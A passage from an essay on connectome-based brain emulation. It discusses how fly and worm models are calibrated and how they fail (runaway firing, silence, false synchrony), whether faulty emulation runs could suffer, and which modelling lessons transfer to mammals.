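Modellers can also let the parameters differ between types of neuron and find them by training. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, which pass on graded signals instead of spikes, as many neurons in the early visual system do. It assumes that neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a time constant, and that all synapses from one given type to another have the same strength. This leaves 734 unknown parameters. A fully general network of the same size, built without the connectome, would have more than two billion.

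They then showed the model clips from an animated film and adjusted the 734 numbers until a second, smaller network could calculate from the simulated neurons' activity how each part of the picture was moving. This second network received the activity from only one instant at a time. Motion can't be detected from a single instant, so the simulated fly neurons had to compare past and present. The Doom fly's training had no similar safeguard.

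The team trained the models without any recordings of neural activity, then compared their predictions with 26 published studies. Some visual neurons respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Experiments had already established which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the typical prediction across the trained models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells the motion of dark ones.

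When the team gave the neurons random values instead of trained ones, the model still got most of the brightness preferences right, presumably because the wiring and the signs of the connections largely determine them. But it predicted the direction of motion poorly. It did about as badly when trained with only three groups of cells (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) instead of the 64 types. Identical neurons were good enough for the taste circuit, but they would probably fail at motion detection, which depends on some inputs arriving later than others.

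### Why different numbers fit the same data

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model 50 times on the same connectome and task, and got 50 different sets of parameters. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies. They did the same in one group of trained models, but responded to downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference, so the models that had T4c backwards did less than half a percent worse than those that had it right.

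In the backwards models, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed into T4, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4c in a live fly could rule out these models. The remaining models would also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, so a single well-chosen recording can settle several unknowns.

Problems like this are common because a circuit has far more adjustable numbers than its output has features, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains. In Shiu and colleagues' model, for example, a modeller could double the weight of every synapse, the outside input, and the gap between resting voltage and threshold. Every neuron would still fire at exactly the same times, so no recording of spikes could show which version was correct.

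The classic demonstration that different circuit parameters can produce the same activity uses the pyloric network, a small group of neurons that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and neuron properties. Versions with widely different values produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. In more recent models of the same network, from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the circuits fired in the same order, yet 7 of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

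Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals might differ from one another as much as the team's models did. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can settle that. Their criticism matters for biology but does little to help someone building an emulation, because even if every crab had identical neurons, a modeller who recorded only the rhythm would not know which of the many parameter sets that produce it the crabs had.

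*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used a modified version of the three-cell model and found that the pyloric rhythm withstands changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. If this held in other circuits, modellers would have less data on the parameters that matter more, since a connectome gives them some information about synapses and almost none about ion channels.

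A full connectome narrows the range of possible models but often doesn't determine which one is right. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stands for the animal. The "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and is trained until it reproduces the teacher's activity. The connectome was often insufficient to fix the dynamics of networks that perform a specific task, so a student could do the task and still work differently inside. An abstract for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) adds that recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and that the theory can indicate which neurons to record.

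In a similar experiment with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring makes reconstructions of activity more accurate. The reconstructed activity correlated with the original at 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, and at 0.38 when each connected to 80%. When the reconstruction also started from rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Synapse counts may provide such estimates, but nobody yet knows how accurately.

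These results concern artificial networks, in which the student starts with the right equations. A modeller of a real worm or fly may also be fitting the wrong equations. Passive recordings are often not enough to determine the parameters of a brain model, so Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments that activate or silence chosen neurons.

### Runaway firing

Most calibration failures only make some neurons fire slightly too much or too little. But where neurons excite one another in a loop, a small error can grow each time the signal goes round.

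Suppose that input from outside makes each neuron in a group fire at a rate *I*, and that the neurons also excite each other. Let *w* be the strength of this feedback, so that a group firing at rate *r* adds *w* times *r* to its own rate. Then *r* = *I* + *wr*, which gives

*r* = *I* / (1 − *w*)

The table shows what happens with *I* = 2 Hz when a modeller gets *w* wrong by 5%.

| True *w* | Correct rate | Rate with *w* 5% too low | Rate with *w* 5% too high |
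|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 Hz | 3.8 Hz | 4.2 Hz |
| 0.95 | 40 Hz | 20.5 Hz | 800 Hz |

At *w* = 0.5, the error would disappear in the noise of most recordings. At *w* = 0.95, the feedback becomes 0.9975, the denominator shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the rate is 20 times too high. At *w* = 1 there is no stable rate, because each round of feedback returns as much activity as it received and the outside input adds more. A modeller therefore can't set one standard of accuracy for the whole brain, because a calibration error that is harmless in one circuit can break another.

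The breakdown may take a while to appear. If the group responds as slowly as the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the rate approaches its final value with a time constant of 20/(1 − *w*) milliseconds. This is 0.4 seconds when *w* is 0.95 but 8 seconds when it is 0.9975. Starting from silence, the faulty group would reach about 94 Hz after one second, compared with about 37 Hz for a correct one. A modeller who ran only one-second trials, as Shiu and colleagues did, might mistake this for an ordinary bad fit. An automatic limit that ended any run in which the group passed 60 Hz would stop this one after about 0.6 simulated seconds.

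The formula leaves out inhibition, which can make a circuit more sensitive to calibration errors. Suppose the group excites itself with strength 10 and also drives neurons that inhibit it with strength 9.5. The net feedback is 0.5, as in the harmless case. But if the modeller sets the excitation 5% too high, it becomes 10.5 and the net feedback becomes 1, so the group has no stable rate. When strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel, a small error can make a circuit unstable even if its overall activity is low.

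The formula also describes a whole group by one average rate and assumes that the response is proportional to the input, with no upper limit. A real neuron with a refractory period of 2.2 milliseconds can't fire faster than about 450 Hz, so the group in the table would level off somewhere below 800 Hz. The formula also keeps *w* constant, whereas many real synapses weaken when they are used heavily, and inhibitory neurons may respond more than proportionally when excitation rises. These effects would stop some runaways early and prevent others, so 800 Hz isn't a forecast for any real circuit. The error would still usually do more damage where the feedback is strong.

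The fly's taste circuit seems to use little of this feedback, which may be why a single constant works so well there. The fly's internal compass does depend on it. The compass is a ring of neurons with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns, and Shiu and colleagues note that an earlier model with similar integrate-and-fire neurons reproduced this behaviour. Calibrating the compass would be better practice than calibrating the taste circuit for work on mammalian cortex, where neurons excite each other heavily.

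### Silence

In a spiking model, a neuron can go quiet abruptly when its input falls below the threshold. Suppose a neuron with the values in Shiu and colleagues' model receives 100 spikes a second through each of 52 excitatory synapses. Its average input is 52 × 0.275 mV × 100 × 0.005 seconds, or 7.15 mV, just over the 7 mV it needs to fire. If that input were steady, it would fire roughly a dozen times a second. If the modeller sets the weight of each synapse 5% too low, the input falls to about 6.8 mV and the neuron fires only when chance fluctuations push its input over the threshold. The neurons that depend on it then lose input too, and the silence can spread. This is probably part of why the model's response to water deteriorated so much when the team lowered this weight by 30%.

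Silence is common even in very small models. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, varied eight parameters of a model of two neurons that inhibit each other and help control the leech's heartbeat. They ran every combination, more than ten million in all, and sorted the two-neuron versions by activity into ten groups, one of which was "silent".

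To guard against both silence and runaway firing, Lappalainen and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed the average activity of each cell type towards a target value. The penalty for falling below the target was 100 times as heavy as the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount. One likely reason is that a neuron stuck below its threshold sends nothing to other cells, so changing the strength of its outgoing synapses doesn't affect the task and gives the training procedure no information about which way to adjust them.

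A silent region can also hide other faults. If a neuron never fires, nobody will notice that its outgoing connections have the wrong strengths or signs, as with the Phantom cells. When modellers later correct its threshold, all those errors take effect at once, so the repair can make the model worse. A model that is mostly silent at rest has therefore been tested less than its score may suggest.

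### False synchrony

A computer can't follow a brain continuously, so most simulations move forward in small steps of time. At the end of each step, the program updates every neuron and checks whether its voltage is above threshold. *Scheduling and simulation flow*, in the documentation for the widely used simulator NEST, explains that most NEST neuron models record a spike as occurring at the end of the step in which the neuron crossed the threshold.

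Suppose one neuron crosses its threshold at 3.1 milliseconds and another at 3.9. In a simulation with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, their spikes stay 0.8 milliseconds apart. With steps of one millisecond, both spikes occur at 4.0, and if the delays are equal they arrive together at any neuron that receives both. Neurons that respond best to simultaneous inputs will then fire when they shouldn't. If one spike was inhibitory and would have arrived just in time to prevent a response, the order of arrival is lost too. In a network with feedback, the extra spikes can line up further neurons in the next round, and large groups may fire in step. This false synchrony can occur even if every biological parameter in the model is right.

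Shifting a spike by a fraction of a millisecond probably matters little in a model like Shiu and colleagues', where synaptic input fades over 5 milliseconds, but modellers have long worked on the problem. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) warn in *Exact subthreshold integration with continuous spike times* that tying spikes to a grid of time steps "can have undesirable consequences", and describe interest in estimating spike times between the grid points. Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues (2010), in *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times*, developed a way to include precise spike times in simulations that otherwise advance step by step.

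Overly long time steps can also produce runaway voltages that the circuit doesn't cause. Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate the voltage, assumes that it keeps changing at the same rate throughout a step. If a neuron has a time constant of 8 milliseconds and the step is 20 milliseconds, a displacement of 1 mV from rest becomes −1.5 mV after one step, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and keeps growing without limit when it should fade away. Lappalainen and colleagues, who trained their model with 20-millisecond steps, avoided this by not letting any time constant fall below the step length.

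The usual remedy is to rerun the simulation with a different time step, as Linssen and Koene suggest, which takes little compute for a fly model. However, modellers need to compare the right outputs. For *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues moved Shiu and colleagues' model onto 12 Intel chips of the type that Rosen's team used for the worm, which meant changing the time steps and rounding and capping the connection weights. To find out what such changes did, they first rebuilt the model in another simulator, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The simulated sugar signal is random, so every run differs, and they compared each neuron's average firing rate over many runs. That is a sensible way to catch runaway firing or silence, but it could easily miss false synchrony, since neurons can fire at the right average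 rate and still fire together when they shouldn't.

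## Whether a faulty run could suffer

A crash in a mouse emulation matters morally only if it can feel something. The welfare argument depends on the assumptions that faulty mammalian runs may involve suffering and that worm and fly runs involve much less. Nobody can test either assumption directly, because nobody has emulated a whole mammalian brain and no agreed test shows whether a system has experiences. Philosophers have instead proposed rules for acting under this uncertainty and made some arguments about what a defective mind would be like.

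### Sandberg's presumption

The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap had set ethics aside, and Sandberg took it up in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as saying that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Anyone who thinks it wrong to pinch a mouse's tail for no reason should therefore think it wrong to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

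In his sentence about tail-pinching, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he also makes a different claim, that the "same cruel impulse" lies behind both acts. This claim is about the person doing the pinching, and it could be true even if the emulation felt nothing. It has little bearing on crashes, since a modeller who enters a wrong synaptic strength by mistake has no cruel impulse.

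The presumption is a sensible guide for researchers while they don't know whether emulations feel, because otherwise each modeller would decide whether their own model can suffer, and would have an obvious interest in the answer. But it gives less guidance about faulty runs. The original was presumably a healthy mouse, and a run with uncontrolled firing in its pain pathways might be far worse off than that mouse, or might have no experience at all. A live mouse with the same disorder would be a closer comparison. The presumption also covers only emulations, and an early model with half its circuits silent may not count as one.

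The analogy also does not guarantee good treatment. Chomanski points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the two species researchers use most.

### Metzinger's argument about defective systems

In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) gives a reason to expect that faulty systems would suffer if they felt anything. He imagines scientists asking an ethics committee for permission to breed human infants with cognitive and perceptual deficits, so that they can study how the infants develop. Any decent committee would refuse. He predicts that the first machines to meet the minimal conditions for consciousness and selfhood would be in much the same position as those infants, because their engineers would have made many mistakes. Their artificial eyes, ears and limbs would work badly.

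Whether defects cause suffering depends on the machine's model of itself. A machine with a stable model of its own body can feel pain as its own, in a particular place. If that model also draws on the mechanisms that keep the machine running, much as human emotions draw on the brainstem, the machine has a built-in concern for its own existence. Losing control of its internal state then feels painful, and a badly built machine would lose control often. Metzinger concludes that the first generations of such machines would very likely have many negative emotions, which their makers might not recognise.

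His argument is about machines in general, and in some ways it is stronger for emulations. A robot has a drive to survive only if it is designed to have one, whereas a faithful emulation of a mouse would inherit the animal's hunger, fear and pain. Its defects would also be sudden. A mouse blind from birth need not suffer from its blindness, but an emulation of an adult mouse with faulty simulated eyes might have the memories and habits of an animal that could see, so its condition would be more like an injury.

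However, Metzinger predicts only that things would probably go badly for machines that are already conscious. That is no reason to think that any particular faulty run is conscious, and many early mouse runs may be too badly broken to feel anything. He also remarks that empirical premises "can be made false". Practising on worms and flies is an attempt to do that, by removing the defects before anyone runs a system that could feel their effects.

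A system without defects could suffer too. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) starts from the role of pain and suffering in regulating behaviour, and doubts that anything could fill that role without suffering. If nothing could, a perfect mouse emulation would suffer whenever the mouse would have, for example if its simulated cage contained no food, and practice on flies couldn't prevent that suffering.

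### What a fault could do to experience

A fault could remove experience, leave ordinary experience intact, cause distress, or harm the emulated animal by blocking relief or action. Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) partly helps to tell these apart. It lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer, though he doesn't claim that together they are enough. On his account, a fault that removes any one of them would prevent suffering. The table gives his conditions, with reconstructed examples of faults in a mouse emulation.

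| Condition | What it requires | A fault that might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | The system experiences something | Silence throughout the brain |
| Self-model | The system consciously represents itself, so it experiences its states as its own | Loss of all signals from the simulated body |
| Negative valence | The system is in a state that it wants to end | Silence in the circuits that make pain unpleasant |
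| Transparency | The system experiences its states as simply real and can't step back from them | No obvious candidate |

A fault would most clearly remove experience if it stopped almost all neurons from firing. There would presumably be nobody to suffer, as Metzinger says of people in a coma or under anaesthesia. Runaway firing or false synchrony may also remove experience if it spreads throughout a mouse emulation's brain. People lose consciousness in generalised seizures, when neurons on both sides of the brain fire together abnormally.

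The comparison with seizures is only suggestive, because some people stay aware during a seizure that affects one part of the brain. A runaway can also take seconds to build up, as in the example of a group with strong feedback, and the rest of the emulated brain might work normally while it does.

Small calibration errors probably don't disrupt ordinary experience. A group of neurons that fires at 4.2 Hz instead of 4 is unlikely to make a mouse's life noticeably worse, since real mice differ from one another by more than that. Such a run would still contain whatever pain or fear its situation would cause in a real mouse, but the fault wouldn't add to it.

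Distress is most likely when a fault is local and the rest of the brain works. In mammals, signals about injury pass through the spinal cord to the brain, and other neurons inhibit them. If a modeller sets the excitation in this pathway slightly too high, the brain may receive constant signals of injury from an uninjured body. The same could happen if the inhibitory neurons are silent. A mouse model that was silent at rest, like Shiu and colleagues' fly model, would lack any resting inhibition that normally limits pain signals. Some people have severe pain for years after nerve damage with no continuing injury, so a fault like this could realistically cause pain in a brain, whether or not it could in software.

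Distress might not need pain pathways. Metzinger writes that a sufferer can't escape an inner representation of "loss of control and functional coherence". An emulated mouse whose simulated legs keep responding late might be in such a state. But he also holds that a system without a coherent self-model can't suffer, so a partial breakdown of the self-model could be worse than a complete one.

The fourth possibility is that the emulation has ordinary experiences but can't act on them. If the motor neurons fall silent or the link to the simulated body fails, an emulated mouse could be hungry or in pain and unable to move. Surgical patients have occasionally woken up while drugs still paralysed them, and some felt pain that they couldn't signal. A modeller who saw a motionless mouse might record only that the run had produced no behaviour.

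A mouse emulation that left out peptides, as today's worm models do, would lack endorphins, which dampen pain in mammals. It would also lack substance P, a peptide that helps to transmit pain signals. Leaving out peptides might therefore increase pain, reduce it, or do both in different circuits, and nobody has shown which.

On the definition Chomanski uses, one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something that it can get only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse would depend on its modellers in this way for everything, including an end to the run. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. This might mean weakening the simulated versions of the synapses that a real drug would weaken. It wouldn't help if the constant activity started beyond the point in the pathway where the drug acts.

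The effects of runaway firing, silence and false synchrony can therefore vary widely, depending on where they occur and how far they spread. Nobody has evidence on how often a fault would fall into each of the four groups. Clinical comparisons can suggest which faults to worry about, but they come from brains that were conscious before something went wrong.

How long the run lasts also matters. Metzinger suggests counting suffering in moments, the smallest units of experience in which a system is in a negative state and feels that state as its own. By this measure, the run's length should be counted in simulated time. A model running at 1/120th of natural speed, like the one at Fudan University, would take two hours to produce one minute of experience. An automatic limit that stopped a runaway after 0.6 simulated seconds would allow few such moments, although Metzinger adds that their intensity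 also counts.

### Why fixing faults can raise the expected harm

Fixing faults makes a run less likely to contain abnormal distress, but also makes it more like a real mouse brain. If a mouse feels because of how its brain works, a more faithful emulation is more likely to feel too. The expected harm of a run is the chance that it feels anything multiplied by how bad its experience would be if it did. The figures below are invented, with severity on an arbitrary scale.

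| Run | Chance of feeling | Severity if it feels | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Half-corrected | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Corrected | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

In this example, the corrected run would be a tenth as bad as the crude one if it felt anything, but it is 20 times as likely to feel something, so its expected harm is twice as high. Repairs reduce expected harm only if they cut the severity of suffering by a larger factor than they raise the chance of feeling. Here, any suffering in the corrected run would have to be less than a twentieth as severe as in the crude run.

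The half-corrected run has the highest expected harm because its brain works well enough to make experience plausible but still has enough faults to make that experience bad. If real mouse emulations follow this pattern, practice on flies would help most by letting a team skip the half-corrected stage. Skipping only the crude stage would remove the least harmful runs and leave the worst ones. Nobody knows whether mouse emulations would follow the pattern. A crude run that feels anything might feel only something faint. Its severity would then be much lower than 10, and the repairs would raise the expected harm even more.

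Total expected harm also depends on the number of runs. A hundred crude runs would have a total expected harm of 10, while 30 corrected runs would have a total of 6. Repairs could therefore still reduce the total if they let a team learn what it wanted to know in fewer runs.

The increase disappears if we apply Sandberg's presumption strictly and treat every run as though it had a mouse's capacity to feel. All three runs then have the same chance of being able to suffer and differ only in how severe the suffering would be, so repairing the crude run cuts the harm by a factor of ten. The presumption may be a good rule for treating a running emulation, but it's a poor way to estimate harm because it gives a barely working network the same weight as a nearly perfect copy.

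### Doubts that software can feel

All of this assumes that a computer model could feel. Chomanski describes the main philosophical disagreement about this. According to functionalism, having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of, so a good enough emulation would have a mind. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued against relying on functionalism. Chomanski quotes his suggestion that consciousness might arise from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats in the brain, which would make the particular hardware of neurons essential. An emulation would then have to copy the brain at a much finer level than most proposals assume, perhaps below the level of whole neurons.

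*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and says Metzinger's argument for a ban on creating artificial consciousness is based on a category error. To make a category error is to attribute to something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a colour to Tuesday. If attributing consciousness to software is such an error, no improvement in fidelity would bring an emulation closer to suffering, and the welfare argument for practising on small animals fails. It's hard to be certain of this without a settled theory of consciousness, and Metzinger bases his caution on the lack of one.

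Doubting that software can feel, without ruling it out, reduces the expected harm of both runs by the same proportion. The 20% for the corrected run could combine a 40% chance that software can feel at all with a 50% chance that, if so, this run has the right organisation. For the crude run, the second chance would be 2.5%. A sceptic who puts the chance that software can feel at 4% would get an expected harm of 0.01 for the crude run and 0.02 for the corrected one. Both are a tenth of what they were, and the corrected run is still twice as bad. The same reduction applies to emulated worms and flies, so this doubt doesn't affect which order of species causes less suffering.

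Mandelbaum's kind of doubt is an exception because it could change how crude and detailed models compare. If feeling depends on chemistry inside neurons, networks of simple integrate-and-fire units would feel nothing however well modellers calibrated them, and the risk of suffering would begin only when someone added the molecular detail. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring that detail first in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies.

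Uncertainty about whether software can feel also doesn't average out over many runs, because the answer is the same for all of them. If software can feel, every run with the right organisation may involve suffering, and if it can't, none does. A team that has run an emulation a thousand times without noticing anything wrong has therefore learned very little about whether the emulation can suffer.

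### Worms, flies and the punished fly

People disagree more about whether worms and flies feel anything than about whether mice do. People who think that experience requires something like a mammalian cortex will deny it to both worms and flies. People who think that it requires only an integrated model of a body moving through the world can more readily attribute it to flies, which keep track of their own heading, than to worms, which have about 300 neurons. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that people should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems, because they might have moral standing.

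The welfare argument depends on worm and fly runs involving much less suffering than mouse runs. This is less obvious than it seems, because a more faithful emulation is more likely to preserve the capacity to feel. Suppose there is a 10% chance that real flies feel anything and a 90% chance that real mice do, and that a good fly emulation has a 50% chance of preserving this capacity and a crude mouse emulation a 5% chance. The fly run then has a 5% chance of feeling something and the mouse run a 4.5% chance, before any discount for doubt about whether software can feel. In this example, fly practice is less harmful per run only if a fly's experiences are less bad than a mouse's. They plausibly are, but no measurement supports any particular ratio. Worm runs are less risky, since on most views worms are less likely than flies to feel anything.

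In the Doom demo, Alex Wormuth's program "punishes" the simulated fly through two of its dopamine neurons. In a living fly, some dopamine neurons respond to things like electric shocks and help the fly learn to avoid whatever came before them, so it's reasonable to ask whether the simulated fly suffers.

Mineault reports that one Reddit user accused people of torturing the virtual fly. He replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". His technical reason is that the demos lack a complete loop from sensation to movement, which in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem". This is good evidence that the demos aren't emulations, but it doesn't by itself justify his claim that they aren't conscious, since a paralysed person is conscious without completing the loop.

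*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, takes nearly the opposite view of a similar project. It describes a March 2026 demonstration by the company Eon Systems as the first in which a complete connectome ran on a computer and drove a simulated body. With mouse and human brains as the declared next targets, it argues that digital suffering is becoming a matter of measurement instead of philosophy. Measurement could show whether an emulated mouse has the same patterns of activity as a live mouse in pain. But functionalists and their critics disagree about whether anyone would feel that activity, and more precise measurement won't settle that.

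The best reason to think the fly isn't suffering is Wormuth's own doubt that it learned anything from the game. Metzinger's conditions require a state that the system wants to end. If the signal doesn't lead the fly to avoid anything, we learn little about the fly from the word "punishment", which describes what the programmer intended.

The argument from precaution applies even if nobody can show that the fly suffers. Metzinger argues that when people can't tell, they should treat any system that can form a conscious self-model, however rudimentary, as an object of moral concern. Chomanski describes the underlying worry that researchers who can't recognise suffering in a system they built also can't stop it. The rule is weak because nobody knows which models have a self-model of this kind, so a cautious person might apply it to nearly everything or to nothing. In the Doom demo, Wormuth would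 lose almost nothing by being cautious, because he could remove the punishment signal and it doesn't seem to have taught the fly much.

Caution would hinder research more in a serious fly emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest scanning an animal that has already been trained, which is one of the better ways to test a model that is supposed to learn. Flies readily learn to avoid a smell they associate with electric shocks, and an emulation that passed a test of this learning would show the aversion that Wormuth's fly seems to lack. The runs most useful for studying learning would therefore also be the most likely to cause pain.

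## Which lessons carry over from worms and flies to mammals

Practising on worms and flies reduces suffering in mammalian emulations only if the fixes researchers make carry over to mammals. This depends mostly on where a fault comes from. Modellers reuse their simulators, image-tracing software and tests from one species to the next, but they have to replace nearly all the numbers that describe the animal. A repaired simulator should still work when researchers use it for a mouse, but a corrected synaptic strength from a fly may be useless in a mouse model.

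### Faults in the tools

Some faults come from the simulation method rather than the animal's biology. For example, time steps that are too long can create false synchrony in any species, and rerunning the simulation with shorter steps exposes it in mice as well as flies.

Simulating the fly connectome has also revealed a memory problem that earlier models of mammalian brains hid. Modellers have usually built large mammalian networks from groups of similar neurons, connected at random with a fixed probability between any two groups. This wiring is regular, so every processor core can be given the same number of neurons. Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories found that an equal division doesn't suit the fly. Most fly neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives input from 10,356 others and one sends output to 9,783. A core that holds such neurons can run out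 of memory, so the team had to divide the network unevenly. A real mouse connectome will almost certainly be irregular too, so this lesson should carry over.

Software for comparing simulators should also carry over. The framework that Rosen and colleagues tested on the worm reads models written in NeuroML, a standard format for describing neurons and networks, and compares the spikes and voltages that two simulators produce. One of its measures, the Victor-Purpura distance, is the smallest weighted total of added, deleted and shifted spikes needed to turn one series of spikes into another. If both simulators receive the same input, this can reveal timing errors that leave the average firing rate unchanged. The calculation is the same for a mouse neuron, and running it on a worm first takes almost no effort.

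Image-tracing software carries over only partly to mammals. It typically makes two kinds of mistake: it splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. Both can make an emulation less faithful. A split, for example, removes every synapse beyond the break from the model. Flies have been good practice, since proofreaders cut their time from 11.2 hours per neuron in 2018 to about 19 minutes in a later project. But correcting the local branches of one axon in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who cite the greater size and complexity of mammalian neurons.

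Size matters a great deal, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the software makes one mistake per 5 millimetres of neuron. A fly neuron with 1 millimetre of branches then has about an 18% chance of containing a mistake. A mouse neuron with 20 millimetres would contain four on average and have a 98% chance of at least one, so a program that looked fairly good in the fly would be wrong about nearly every neuron in the mouse. Any fault that is rare per neuron, per synapse or per message between processors may likewise stay hidden in a fly and appear only when the model is 500 times larger.

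Tracing methods can also improve in mammals first. Brainbow, which labels neurons in many colours so that people can tell them apart, began in mice in 2007, and researchers later adapted it to flies. PATHFINDER, a recent AI proofreading system, reportedly raised throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Practice on small animals is one of several ways to improve these tools, and some progress would happen without it.

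Some of the code that connects a brain model to its body should carry over. The simulated fly body NeuroMechFly has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom at its joints, and another simulated fly can stick to surfaces as real flies do. A mouse needs a different body, but the program still has to send spikes to the muscles and sensations back to the neurons at the right simulated time. If a bug in this exchange makes a fly's legs respond late, fixing it would protect an emulated mouse from the same loss of control.

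Test designs probably carry over best. In principle, researchers working on any species can scramble the wiring, hold back some behaviours from training and check whether the model loses the right ability when a neuron is silenced. The exception is any test that requires stimulating nearly every neuron, as the Princeton team did in the worm's head. Even advanced methods can only use light to reach about 1 to 1.3 millimetres into a mouse's brain, so researchers would need electrodes or coarser methods for the deeper regions.

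### Numbers that belong to the animal

Synaptic strengths probably carry over badly from flies to mammals. The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain. But it has about 523 million synapses, compared with roughly 50 million in the fly, which works out to about 12 times as many per neuron. If a modeller gave each mouse synapse the strength that worked for the fly's taste circuit, the average neuron would receive about 12 times as much excitation and inhibition at the same firing rates.

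Setting the strength of each connection by its share of all the synapses onto the receiving neuron might avoid this problem. Under this rule, a neuron with 12 times as many synapses doesn't receive 12 times as much input. Vishwanathan's team used it to model about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of one zebrafish larva, and the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other larvae. Shiu and colleagues' fly model instead gave every synapse the same strength, and it also worked in its own circuit. Studies of small animals can therefore show that several rules are plausible, but researchers would need recordings from mammals to choose between them.

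A worm's nervous system is less like a mouse's than a fly's is. Few worm neurons spike, and the worm's motor neurons seem to lack the sodium channels that produce most spikes in mammals. Modellers therefore learn very little from worms about firing thresholds and refractory periods, which help determine whether activity in a mammalian network grows out of control or dies out. The receiving side of a worm's synapse also contains only about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's.

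Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that fly neurons of the same type behave alike. This is reasonable because wiring seems fairly similar from fly to fly, although researchers have compared few complete maps so far. In a mouse's cortex, however, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so two synapses joining the same two types of neuron may differ greatly in strength. A modeller who gave them the same strength would leave out part of what the mouse had learned.

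Lessons do not always carry over even between members of one species. Immer's team built a model to predict activity in a zebrafish's brain, and training it first on two other fish did not improve it. Zanichelli and colleagues warn against reading much into one attempt on a new benchmark. Still, modellers who can't yet transfer a trained model between two fish have little reason to expect transfer between a fly and a mouse to work.

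Neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, differ too. The worm has about 160 genes for neuropeptide precursors, the fly about 50, and the mouse 40 to 45 by the usual count. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so peptides may matter less in a mouse than the Princeton experiments suggest. But mice do use them, and biochemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

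Modellers could reuse the code that lets a neuron release a peptide and lets distant neurons with the right receptor respond, but they would have to learn from mice which neurons release which peptide, how far it travels and how strongly it acts. Researchers already have sensors that detect a few peptides in living mice, including enkephalins and dynorphins, which are opioids the body makes and are involved in pain.

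### Faults that only a mammal would have

Mammalian cortex depends on a balance of strong excitation and inhibition, which small calibration errors can upset. The fly offers limited practice at maintaining that balance. Calibrating a model of the fly's internal compass could teach a modeller how to detect instability and stop a run, but it can't show whether a particular set of parameter values will keep excitation and inhibition balanced across six layers of cortex with dozens of cell types.

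Large dendrites create another difficulty. Most fly models give each neuron a single voltage, but in many mammalian neurons, a branch of the dendrite can produce a local spike, which the cell body may or may not pass on. To reproduce this, modellers split the neuron into connected compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may often be enough, although detailed models use dozens or thousands. BAAIWorm's neurons also have compartments, so modellers can use worm models to debug the mathematics, but not to learn which branches of a mouse neuron produce spikes or under what conditions.

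Learning faults may be the hardest to catch because they build up slowly. Hebb's rule, a simple rule for learning in cortex, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. A stronger synapse makes the two neurons more likely to be active together, which strengthens it further, so modellers have to limit this growth. Suppose they set the limit wrongly, and the feedback in a group of neurons grows by 1% per simulated minute. The group starts with feedback of 0.5 and fires at 4 Hz, as in the earlier example.

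| Simulated time | Feedback | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
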